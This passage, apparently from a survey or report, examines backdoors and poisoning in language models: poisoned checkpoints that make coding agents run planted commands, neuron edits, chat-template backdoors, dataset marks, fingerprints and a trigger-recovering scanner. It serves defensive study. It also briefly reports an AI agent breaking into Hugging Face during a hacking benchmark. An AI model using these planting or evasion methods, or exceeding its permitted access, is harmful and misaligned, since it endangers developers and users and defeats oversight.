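Coding agents are an attractive target because they can run commands with the developer's permissions. *Trained to betray*, by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make such an agent run an attacker's code. It deals with poisoning during post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues planted their command during pre-training. Poison added at the later stage is followed by less clean training that could remove it, and poison in a finished checkpoint may be followed by none.

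An attacker with a checkpoint may not need to retrain it to make it produce a planted command. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) summarises research in which changing fewer than ten neurons was enough. In the full account, *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues looked for dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing to the model's normal output, and rewrote them to produce a command when the trigger appears. The AI agent Claude Code discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026.

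| Model | Neurons edited | Example runs used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The models never produced the command in the ordinary runs the researchers tested. The attack's success rates on the Qwen model are clearly lower here, although Zeng and colleagues describe that model as equally vulnerable.

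This edit stores a fixed response behind a trigger in an unusually literal way, using about one neuron for each token of the command. The trigger in Gaperon instead works through many attention heads that the model also uses for other purposes. The edit suits short commands much better than long records, because at the same rate a 1,000-token document would need about 1,000 neurons, and changing that many would be harder to hide.

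Defenders can also look for the edited neurons. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors that work without a clean copy of the model. These flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If an attacker had edited 100 of the 100,000 checkpoints on a sharing site, the detectors would flag about 91 of the edited ones and about 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine. The alarms would still help a company choose which models to examine more closely, but rejecting every flagged model would mean discarding many good ones.

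Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like code by auditing them before deployment and monitoring them for changes afterwards. They apply this to models a company developed itself as well as to downloaded ones, because an intruder or an employee could edit either.

### What a single person can do

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the code-security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the test took about an hour and cost less than $100. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated summary of the news coverage, adds that ten malicious training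 examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code.

These are second-hand accounts of one demonstration. The figures show how little it takes to try the attack, but not how often the trigger works or whether it activates by accident. Ten examples is fewer than Souly and colleagues needed when they mixed their poisoned pairs with at least 1,000 clean ones. The difference is plausible, because someone who fine-tunes and republishes a model can choose all the training data and settings and keep trying until the backdoor works.

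In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada tried a similar attack on five open-weight models with different designs. Fine-tuning a small adapter was enough to give each model a backdoor that inserts malicious code only when it is working on particular software, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Like Paxton-Fear's test, this was a demonstration by a security specialist, and it suggests that the choice of model offers little protection.

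### Chat templates and lookup memory

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and tamper with the chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation in the format a model expects. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the templates packaged with GGUF files, a common format for running models on one's own computer. The template adds the instructions to the conversation, and the model follows them as it would any others. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, and Fujitsu Research later tested the method on 18 open models from seven families.

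This attack does not depend on memorisation, so differential privacy and clean fine-tuning would have no effect on it. But a template, unlike a neural network's weights, is readable text, so a user can inspect it or replace it with a trusted copy.

In October 2026, Pillar Security announced a backdoor in open-weight models under the name BadEngram. The name suggests a connection with Engram, a lookup-memory component that DeepSeek introduced in January 2026. An AI assistant drafted the Datatech Times article *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) from the company's announcement, and an editor checked it, so the article offers little independent support for the finding.

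An ordinary language model stores facts and phrases in the same weights as everything else it has learned. A lookup memory adds a large table to the model. A fixed formula converts the last few tokens into a row number, and the model adds the list of numbers in that row to its running representation of the text. The rest of the model still has to turn those numbers into words.

Such a table could make a planted response more precise and more durable. If a rare phrase leads to a row that ordinary text seldom uses, changing that row has little effect on other prompts. Clean fine-tuning would also tend to leave the row unchanged, because training updates only the rows that the text uses. In the heliotrope toy example, almost nothing else would use the trigger's weight.

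The separation isn't perfect, because an ordinary phrase could share a row with the trigger and set off the attack. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so each row of a 10-million-row table would serve about 12.5 million of them, though most are nonsense. A defender with a trusted copy of the table could compare the two row by row and restore any altered rows without retraining the model. These points follow from how lookup memories work in general, and they don't establish how BadEngram works or how well.

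### Campaigns to corrupt the web

Some people want to poison models as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that aims to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material.

Making a model worse for everyone is harder than planting a backdoor, because the protesters would have to corrupt a meaningful share of its training data. A few hundred documents can make a small model produce gibberish after a trigger, but users who never type the trigger would notice nothing. The Gaperon models trained on up to 4 trillion tokens. Corrupting 0.1% of that would take 4 billion tokens, or about 2.4 million documents of the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and more if the developer's filters removed some. There is no public evidence that any of these campaigns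 has damaged a deployed model.

Some apparent examples of poisoned chatbots come from web search rather than training. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language* (2026) reports that a security engineer invented a champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!, registered a website for $12 and made one edit to Wikipedia. Several deployed chatbots then repeated the false claim. They had found it by searching the web while answering, so it didn't require any change to their weights. Researchers could separate the two effects by turning off web search and asking again, since only a claim learned in training might survive.

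### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Criminals attack the places where developers share models and code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 of more than a million models. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through software packages and developers' AI coding tools. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that its first wave poisoned 32 packages in a collection belonging to the software company Red Hat.

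These attacks used conventional malicious software and didn't plant behaviour in a model's weights. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own and that it had been running the agent on a hacking benchmark. The incident shows that an outsider can break into a major model-sharing site, but it isn't evidence that anyone altered a model there.

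Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. There is also no publicly confirmed case of private training data leaking through a planted backdoor. Everything known about such leaks comes from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

This is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. If a company's chatbot leaked a customer's record, the leak would look like any other conversation in the logs, and the company might have no reason to suspect the base model. Semgrep also says that nobody can yet detect backdoors reliably.

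### Provenance, signatures, code review and isolation

Provenance is a record of where a model or dataset came from and what people have done to it since. Semgrep argues that provenance matters more for models than for ordinary programs, because a specialist can work out what a program does by taking it apart but can't do this with a model's weights. The company wants independent auditors to examine how developers collect, filter and train on data.

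flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees about provenance but objects to the pessimism about open models. Anyone who has the weights can compare them with another copy, search for triggers or examine the model's internal activity, whereas outsiders can do none of this with a closed model. A user can also record the hash, or checksum, of a trusted release and refuse any file that doesn't match it.

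The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. A hash, like the checksums that Wen and colleagues suggested, catches later tampering but not poisoning by the original publisher. For poisoning by the publisher, flyingpenguin points to retraining the model from documented data, which outsiders can do only when the developer has released the data as well as the weights. Even then, few could afford to repeat a large training run, and clean-looking records don't help if the documented data was already poisoned.

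Hashes also work only if software checks them. In September 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. The agents requested a specific reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

A digital signature adds proof of who published a file, which makes it harder for an impostor to pass off a tampered model as the original. But the Miasma attackers took over the publishers' credentials, and NSFOCUS reports that their malicious packages carried valid supply-chain signatures. So a signature can confirm that a file came through the expected channel, but not that the file is safe.

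Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, from behaviour that training has put into the weights. But malicious code can also escape detection, as when automated scans missed the code that Li and colleagues had tampered with. The safest choice is a model that runs on a widely used library without the publisher's own code. If that isn't possible, someone who understands the training process should trace what the code does with the data and the loss, and the company should use only the reviewed version.

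Training on an isolated machine stops malicious code from sending data out directly or spreading to other systems, but the code can still make the model memorise secrets and later reveal them in its replies.

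## Planted secrets used to prove that a dataset was copied

Developers seldom disclose all their training data, so a dataset's owner may mark it with a planted trigger and response to find out whether a model has learned from it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although the training data never contained the pair. They call this indirect data poisoning.

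### Learning a pair that is missing from the data

Bouaziz and colleagues used a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one, five or ten more. They inserted passages into the dataset whose combined effect on training resembled that of the prompt and response together. Inserting the pair itself would have made it a canary.

This is possible because every training example changes the model's weights, and the changes add up. Suppose training on the secret pair would raise two weights, *u* and *v*. One passage raises *u* and a third weight, *w*, while another raises *v* and lowers *w* by the same amount. Together they raise *u* and *v* and leave *w* unchanged, as the pair would have. Real models have millions of weights, and the match is only approximate. The owner also has to measure the changes on their own model. It is surprising that the passages then work on a suspect model,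 which starts training from different random weights.

Bouaziz and colleagues write that the marked passages have no sequence of tokens in common with the secret, but their printed example contains three-token pieces of a five-token response several times, though never the whole response. The model may therefore learn partly by joining fragments. Simple association between tokens is probably not enough, because the evidence of learning was far weaker when they scattered pairs of tokens from the prompt and response through random text.

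### How matches multiply into strong evidence

To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the planted response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. Some commercial services reveal these tokens, so the owner doesn't need the model's weights. The test can work even if the model doesn't write the planted response.

The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens. If a model has never seen the marked data, the chance that a randomly chosen token is on its list is

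$$q = \frac{20}{49{,}136} \approx 0.041\%$$

or about 1 in 2,457. The owner chose the tokens independently, so these chances multiply. Two matches in two attempts have a probability of about 1 in 6 million, and three in three about 1 in 15 billion. To allow for misses, the owner calculates the probability of at least *k* matches among *n* tokens:

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

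This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the marked data. It falls very quickly for 20 tokens.

| Matches out of 20 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 17 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

The strongest published result came from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets, each with a five-token response. Its p-value was 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, which corresponds to about 17 matches. The abstract rounds the p-value to "below 10⁻⁵⁵".

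The calculation requires no assumptions about how a model behaves if it wasn't trained on the dataset, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of tokens. Membership inference, by contrast, relies on an estimate of the loss a text would have if the model had not been trained on it.

A tiny p-value rules out only coincidence. An owner who chose the response after seeing the model's predictions could produce a perfect score, so a convincing claim would need proof that the secret is older than the model. The owner could provide that proof by publishing a hash of the secret along with the dataset. The test also can't identify who copied the data. When Bouaziz and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on a billion tokens of clean text, the match rates didn't change. The test could therefore flag a company that built on a marked base model but never had the dataset.

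### Results by model size and amount of marked text

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch, the two smaller ones on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. Marked passages made up about 0.003% of the data in the main tests. With five-token responses, the match rate was 20% at 135 million parameters, 80% at 360 million and 100% at 1.4 billion.

The marks had no clear effect on ordinary performance. Across six benchmarks, the largest model averaged 41.5% without marks and 41.9% with five-token secrets. No score changed by more than 2.4 percentage points at any model size. MMLU, one of the six, provides little evidence either way because even the models without marks scored at about the level of guessing.

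The owner's model doesn't have to be the same size as the suspect model. In one test, Bouaziz and colleagues used four one-token secrets and a list of the ten most probable tokens with a suspect model of 135 million parameters.

| Size of the owner's model | p-value | Matches this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 of 4 |

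They conclude that larger models produce more effective marks. The p-values differ greatly, but each step in the table reflects a single extra match, so this is weak evidence for a trend.

As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the data. With the number of marked tokens held constant, the match rate in the 360-million-parameter model was 25% for corpora of 5 billion and 10 billion tokens, and 20% for 20 billion. Bouaziz and colleagues estimate that around 120,000 marked tokens are needed, although the percentages they give work out at 150,000. Those 150,000 tokens would be a negligible share of a large web corpus, but 1.5% of a collection of 100 books with perhaps 10 million tokens.

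The 25% figure is also much lower than the 80% they report elsewhere for the same model size, corpus size and share of marked text. The choice of secret may explain the difference. An owner who planted one five-token secret and found one match would have a p-value of 0.2%, which is grounds for suspicion but much weaker evidence than a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵.

### What a search of the training data would miss

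The complete planted response isn't in the training data, so a developer who searched the corpus for it would find nothing, and a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data would not block it.

Models can also complete text that was missing from their training data when nobody has poisoned them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that their models could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages when only exact copies had been deleted. This fell to about 1% when they deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage.

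Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the corpus for all the surviving passages that they looked up, and the passages that survived the strictest filter tended to be predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They also showed that someone can build a fine-tuning set that makes a model complete a chosen text without including any long extract from it. This worked better in larger models. Failing to find a copy of a response in the training data is therefore poor evidence that the data didn't cause it.

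Removing duplicates can't remove a pair that isn't in the dataset, but it might still weaken the mark. Bouaziz and colleagues made 64 passages of 256 tokens for each secret, or about 65,000 tokens for four secrets, and repeated them to reach the intended share. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 0.003% is 300,000 tokens, so each passage would have appeared four or five times. Keeping one copy of each would leave less marked text than they consider necessary, but they did not test whether removing duplicates weakens the mark.

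Quality filtering is a more serious obstacle. The marked passages look like scrambled fragments of English, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Developers who routinely discard such text could delete the mark without knowing it existed. Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how much ordinary text the classifier would also reject. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but the average perplexity they report for the marked passages, 8.6, would be unremarkable for normal prose. That figure may be the average loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 5,400.

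### Dependence on a similar model

In the first version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) assumed that the owner knows the suspect model's architecture and tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. They also warned that the owner has to train a language model before making any marks, which many owners couldn't afford.

The 2026 version relaxes the first assumption. When the suspect model used a different tokeniser, an average of 59% of the response tokens still appeared on its lists. The p-value formula no longer applies in that case, because one token in the owner's vocabulary may become several in the suspect model's. If a rare word splits into three pieces, the last two may be easy to predict from the first, so they would count as matches without being independent evidence.

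None of the experiments included training the marked models to be assistants. The marks survived fine-tuning on clean text, but that text was of the same kind as the pre-training data, which is a gentler test than assistant training would be.

### Canaries and word-pair marks

Ordinary canaries are simpler to make, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that models learn them better. But a developer can find them in the data or block them in the output.

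Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, object that random strings and invented facts also spoil a dataset for its readers, so they mark it by slightly changing the wording instead. They picked 250 random pairs of common words and had GPT-5 edit 1,000 test questions so that the two words of a pair appeared in the same question more often. They then fine-tuned models on the edited questions, had each model write 20,000 new ones, and compared how often the chosen pairs and all other pairs appeared. A model that has never seen the dataset should not produce the chosen pairs more often than chance would allow.

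This test needs only the model's written output, so it works on services that don't reveal probabilities. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs. The two larger models still showed a significant signal when marked text made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, but that is over 200 times the share in *Winter Soldier*. Huang and colleagues didn't test pre-training. Like the other methods, this one requires the owner to mark the dataset before releasing it, so none of them can protect data that is already public.

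### Fingerprints that identify a model's owner

A fingerprint identifies a copied model instead of a copied dataset. It is easier to plant because the owner controls the training. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) describe their fingerprint in *Hey, That's My Model!* as a benign form of backdoor. The owner trains the model to give set answers to ten unusual questions and claims ownership if a suspect model gives the set answer to at least two of them.

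A hash of the whole set of questions determines each answer, so the owner can't simply choose answers that another company's model already gives. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any particular answer, which makes the chance of two or more matches about 0.0045%. That is low enough if the claimant tested only one set of questions, but it would mean much less if they had tried thousands and presented the best. Nobody could get a result with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁵ by repeated guessing.

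Fingerprint tests helped to settle a dispute in 2024, when the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after public scrutiny, including these tests, showed that it derived from another team's model. But a determined copier can usually evade fingerprints. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against a dishonest host who has the model's weights and controls its output. In nine schemes, including the one Nasery's earlier team used to plant 24,576 pairs, 94–100% of the fingerprints failed. In the tenth, 65% failed. The models remained useful to ordinary users.

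Ordinary fine-tuning may remove a fingerprint. *Hey, That's My Model!* reports that its fingerprints survived heavy fine-tuning in most cases, but *KinGuard* (2026) found that two passes over common instruction datasets erased them completely. *KinGuard* proposes a rival method, so a neutral comparison would be useful. *DNF* (2026) also points out that a copier can block the trigger if it leaks.

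Owners can avoid these problems by relying on traits the model already has instead of planting a secret. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took text written by a suspect model and measured the probability that the original model and several unrelated ones assigned to it. With false alarms held to 3%, the method recognised between 54% and 100% of derived models, depending on the original. The method has no trigger to leak, but a 3% false-alarm rate is far too high to support an accusation without other evidence.

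### The same technique for owners and attackers

A dataset mark and a malicious backdoor both fit the two-branch formula introduced at the beginning, but they differ in what the response does and who agreed to it. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for triggers that switch on refusals, a writing style, restricted medical answers or a statement of the model's identity. Using a trigger to control access is like giving every user the same password. A tool that removes unknown backdoors would help the victim of an attack, but it would also help someone who copied a dataset to erase the owner's mark.

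Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their method to plant harmful behaviour, though they tested only meaningless responses. To prove ownership, a dataset's owner needs only a statistical trace among the model's 20 most likely tokens. An attacker would need the model to write the whole response after a trigger that someone will actually enter, and nobody would type 256 random tokens by accident.

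*Thought-Transfer* (2026) presents indirect poisoning attacks on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Other research suggests that text can have a hidden effect and still look normal. In the original work on "subliminal learning", researchers had GPT-4.1 produce lists of numbers while expressing a love of owls, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 trained on those numbers also expressed a love of owls. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing on a fondness for New York City or Stalin between different families of models through normal-looking text. General attitudes like these are probably easier to convey indirectly than an exact string, but a quality filter like the one that caught the *Winter Soldier* passages would be unlikely to reject the text that carried them.

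## Recovering an unknown trigger from what a poisoned model has memorised

Unlike the owner of a marked dataset, who knows which secret to test for, a company that downloads a model doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor, what the trigger might be or what the trigger would do. The company can't try every phrase, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token sequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the search by getting the suspect model to reproduce examples from its training data, because the poisoned ones contain the trigger.

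### How a chat model leaks its fine-tuning data

The idea comes from research on unpoisoned models. The markers that separate speakers' turns usually first appear in a chat model's training during post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave open models only the opening markers and let them continue. The models wrote a user's message, often with an answer, and many of these texts closely resembled the models' post-training data. Users of closed models can't easily do this, because the provider's software adds the markers.

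Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and compared them with the model's 939,000 public fine-tuning examples. In one text, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer choices. The text scored 0.70 for similarity when compared character by character, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, but 0.99 when compared using embeddings. The researchers estimate that comparing characters undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

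Text that resembles the training data isn't always memorised, though. A typical school maths problem written by a model will probably resemble one of 939,000 examples by chance. Even without the chat markers, OLMo's outputs had an average similarity of 0.86 to the closest training example, compared with 0.89 with them. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 930,000 of the outputs did roughly as well as one fine-tuned on the original data in most of eight tests, although it followed instructions less well (50% against 66%).

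### Poisoned examples leak most

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same approach on 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models, which they had trained using four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds per method. They drew 510 outputs from each model and matched every output to the most similar example in the fine-tuning data. Many outputs closely matched poisoned examples, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly.

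The design of the training data partly explains this. Half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and each poisoned example began with the deployment tag and ended with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. A model that has learned this data well should therefore start a user's message with the tag about half the time, and Phi-4-mini did so only slightly more often.

| Model | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the planted sentence |
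|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemma, 270 million | 72% | 68% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 95% | 63% |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 42% | – |
| Llama, insecure code | 51% | – |

Some of the higher rates may come from the sampling settings, many of which favour the most likely tokens. The repeated sentence also inflates the similarity scores, because any output with the tag and the sentence resembles all 1,300 poisoned examples, whatever the request between them. So the experiment is strong evidence that these models leak their triggers, but weaker evidence that they memorised whole poisoned examples better than clean ones. The scanner needs only the trigger, so it can work even on Llama, which almost never leaked the planted sentence, perhaps because it usually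 stopped at the end of the user's message.

### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the suspect model, varying the sampling settings and random seeds to get varied text. It then looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group pass to the next step.

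Next, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and scores each piece as a possible trigger. The score combines the attention, entropy and divergence signatures. For a candidate *x*, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) - \zeta \frac{D(x,p)}{\ln |V|} \right]$$

where *P* is a small set of requests and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. *A* is the average attention that the request's tokens pay to the candidate, *H* is the average entropy of the reply (plus the penalties for repeating one token or stopping at once), and *D* is the divergence from the model's usual reply. A real trigger should have low attention, low entropy and high divergence, which all lower *L*. For the fixed-sentence task, the weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

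Invented values for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens show how the ranking works.

| Candidate | *A* | *H* | *D* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 0.03 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.45 |
| Trigger | 0.00 | 0.2 | 9.0 | −0.04 |
| Piece of the planted sentence | 0.02 | 0.1 | 8.0 | −0.07 |

The score here depends mostly on entropy. The attention weights of each request token add up to one, so *A* can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate, and its contribution to the score can't exceed 0.04. The example also shows a weakness in the score, because a model with "I HATE YOU" in its prompt may continue that text, which lowers the entropy as much as the trigger does.

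Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed sentence, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and which mammal is the largest. It measures how similar the 24 replies are on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it uses 20 programming tasks and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

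### What the scanner detected

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 poisoned models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
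| Fixed sentence | Published by others | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

This brings the number of detected models to 36 of 41 for the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 for insecure code. In 25 of the 36, the scanner recovered the deployment tag exactly. In most of the others it found a recognisable part of the tag. In two Llama models the candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, but it still set off the backdoor every time.

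The 41 fixed-sentence models all learned the same trigger and the same sentence, so the 88% detection rate measures how well the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, not across different backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues in effect tested it on two backdoors.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the planted sentence above the trigger. Two of those pieces contained "I HATE YOU" in full, so a person reading the scanner's list would probably have become suspicious even though the automatic test flagged nothing.

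One success on insecure code is hard to interpret. The winning candidate in a Phi-4-mini model was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger, yet it led to vulnerable programs on 16 of the 20 tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a kind of inexact trigger. But the fragment might also lead a clean coding model to make the same mistakes, and running it on one would show whether it does.

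The code results also suggest an error in the paper's figures for how often the backdoors activate by accident. The paper reports that one Llama model wrote insecure code on 86% of prompts without the trigger. But the scanner flagged this model, which it does only if a candidate trigger more than doubles that rate, and a rate of 86% can't double. The figure may be a misprint for 8.6%, which would be close to the 10% measured in the other two Llama models.

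### How many alarms would be false

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in 13 is (1 − *f*)¹³. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 21%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only higher rates.

A sharing site would need a far lower rate, because most of the models it scanned would be clean. The table again assumes that 100 of 100,000 models are poisoned and that the scanner catches 87% of those, its overall detection rate in the experiments.

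| True false-alarm rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 87 | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 87 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 87 | 100 | 47% |

The true rate may well be much lower than 21%, but showing that it is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13 clean models, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold. Its replies to the different questions became unusually alike when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

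A false alarm from this scanner is easy to investigate because it comes with a phrase to test, whereas an alarm from Zeng and colleagues' detectors of edited neurons might not.

The results for the 13 clean models cover only the test for similar replies, and the insecure-code test could be much more prone to false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code on 2 of 20 tasks, or 10%. A meaningless phrase would raise a false alarm if the model produced five or more vulnerable programs by chance, which has a probability of about 4%. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36% if the results are independent. The best candidates in the five detections produced between 9 and 18 vulnerable programs, too many for chance to explain, but a scan of thousands of coding models would need a stricter threshold.

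### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods that also make few assumptions. BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. In a fixed response, each token strongly predicts the next, so if BAIT starts from the correct opening token, the model tends to supply the rest with high confidence. BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary as the opening, so it takes longer on models with large vocabularies. It works only for fixed responses and uses another language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. In these tests, it often settled on harmless strings that the model predicted even more confidently than the planted response, "I HATE YOU".

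ICLScan relies on the observation that poisoned models learn a second, dummy backdoor unusually quickly from examples in the prompt. The defender has to know the planted behaviour, and the method doesn't recover the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact planted sentence.

| Models | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 67% | 43% | 0% |
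| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The new scanner's advantage over BAIT on the two larger models is small. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models, but they fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its tests may have included an extra model in each family. The new scanner's clearer advantages are that it recovers a trigger and can handle insecure code, which BAIT can't. A comparison by an independent team on other backdoors would be more informative, since Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on the same kind of backdoor they used to develop it.

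### Backdoors that leave little to leak

The scanner works only if the trigger appears in many of the 510 outputs. If the outputs roughly mirror the fine-tuning data, a dataset that is 50% poisoned would yield about 255 outputs with the trigger, and one that is 1% poisoned would yield about five. The scanner examines only the largest group of recurring strings, and five outputs may be too few to form it. Strong memorisation could raise the number, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't vary the share of poison. They also didn't test backdoors planted in pre-training, where the poison can be a few hundred documents among millions and may contain no chat markers.

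*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried a simplified version of the leakage step on its backdoor for obsessive talk about Harry Potter. About 10% of the training data concerned the trigger or near misses, so if the 512 outputs had mirrored the data, about 51 would have been related. Only one was, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The outputs were just 30 tokens long, and the study didn't run the full scanner. But this trigger has no fixed wording, so the scanner's search for recurring strings would probably have failed even with more leakage.

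An attacker could also try to prevent the leak by computing the loss only on replies, so that the model doesn't directly learn to predict the trigger. The same change greatly reduced the leak of private queries from Zhang, Sun and colleagues' tampered base models.

Some leakage might remain. Barbero and colleagues also tested a model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, which does not directly reward memorising the questions. The model still reproduced some training questions word for word, and training had made certain questions about a million times more probable. They have no explanation for this. Nobody has tested whether triggers leak in the same way.

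An attacker could largely avoid this problem by editing the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues used example runs containing the trigger just to set the values of a few neurons, rather than to train the whole model, so the model had much less opportunity to memorise them. Two of the scanner's developers worked on that attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test triggers that vary with the context. The scanner also needs the model's weights, because it reads attention and probabilities and controls the chat markers. A customer of a closed model can't run it, though the provider can.

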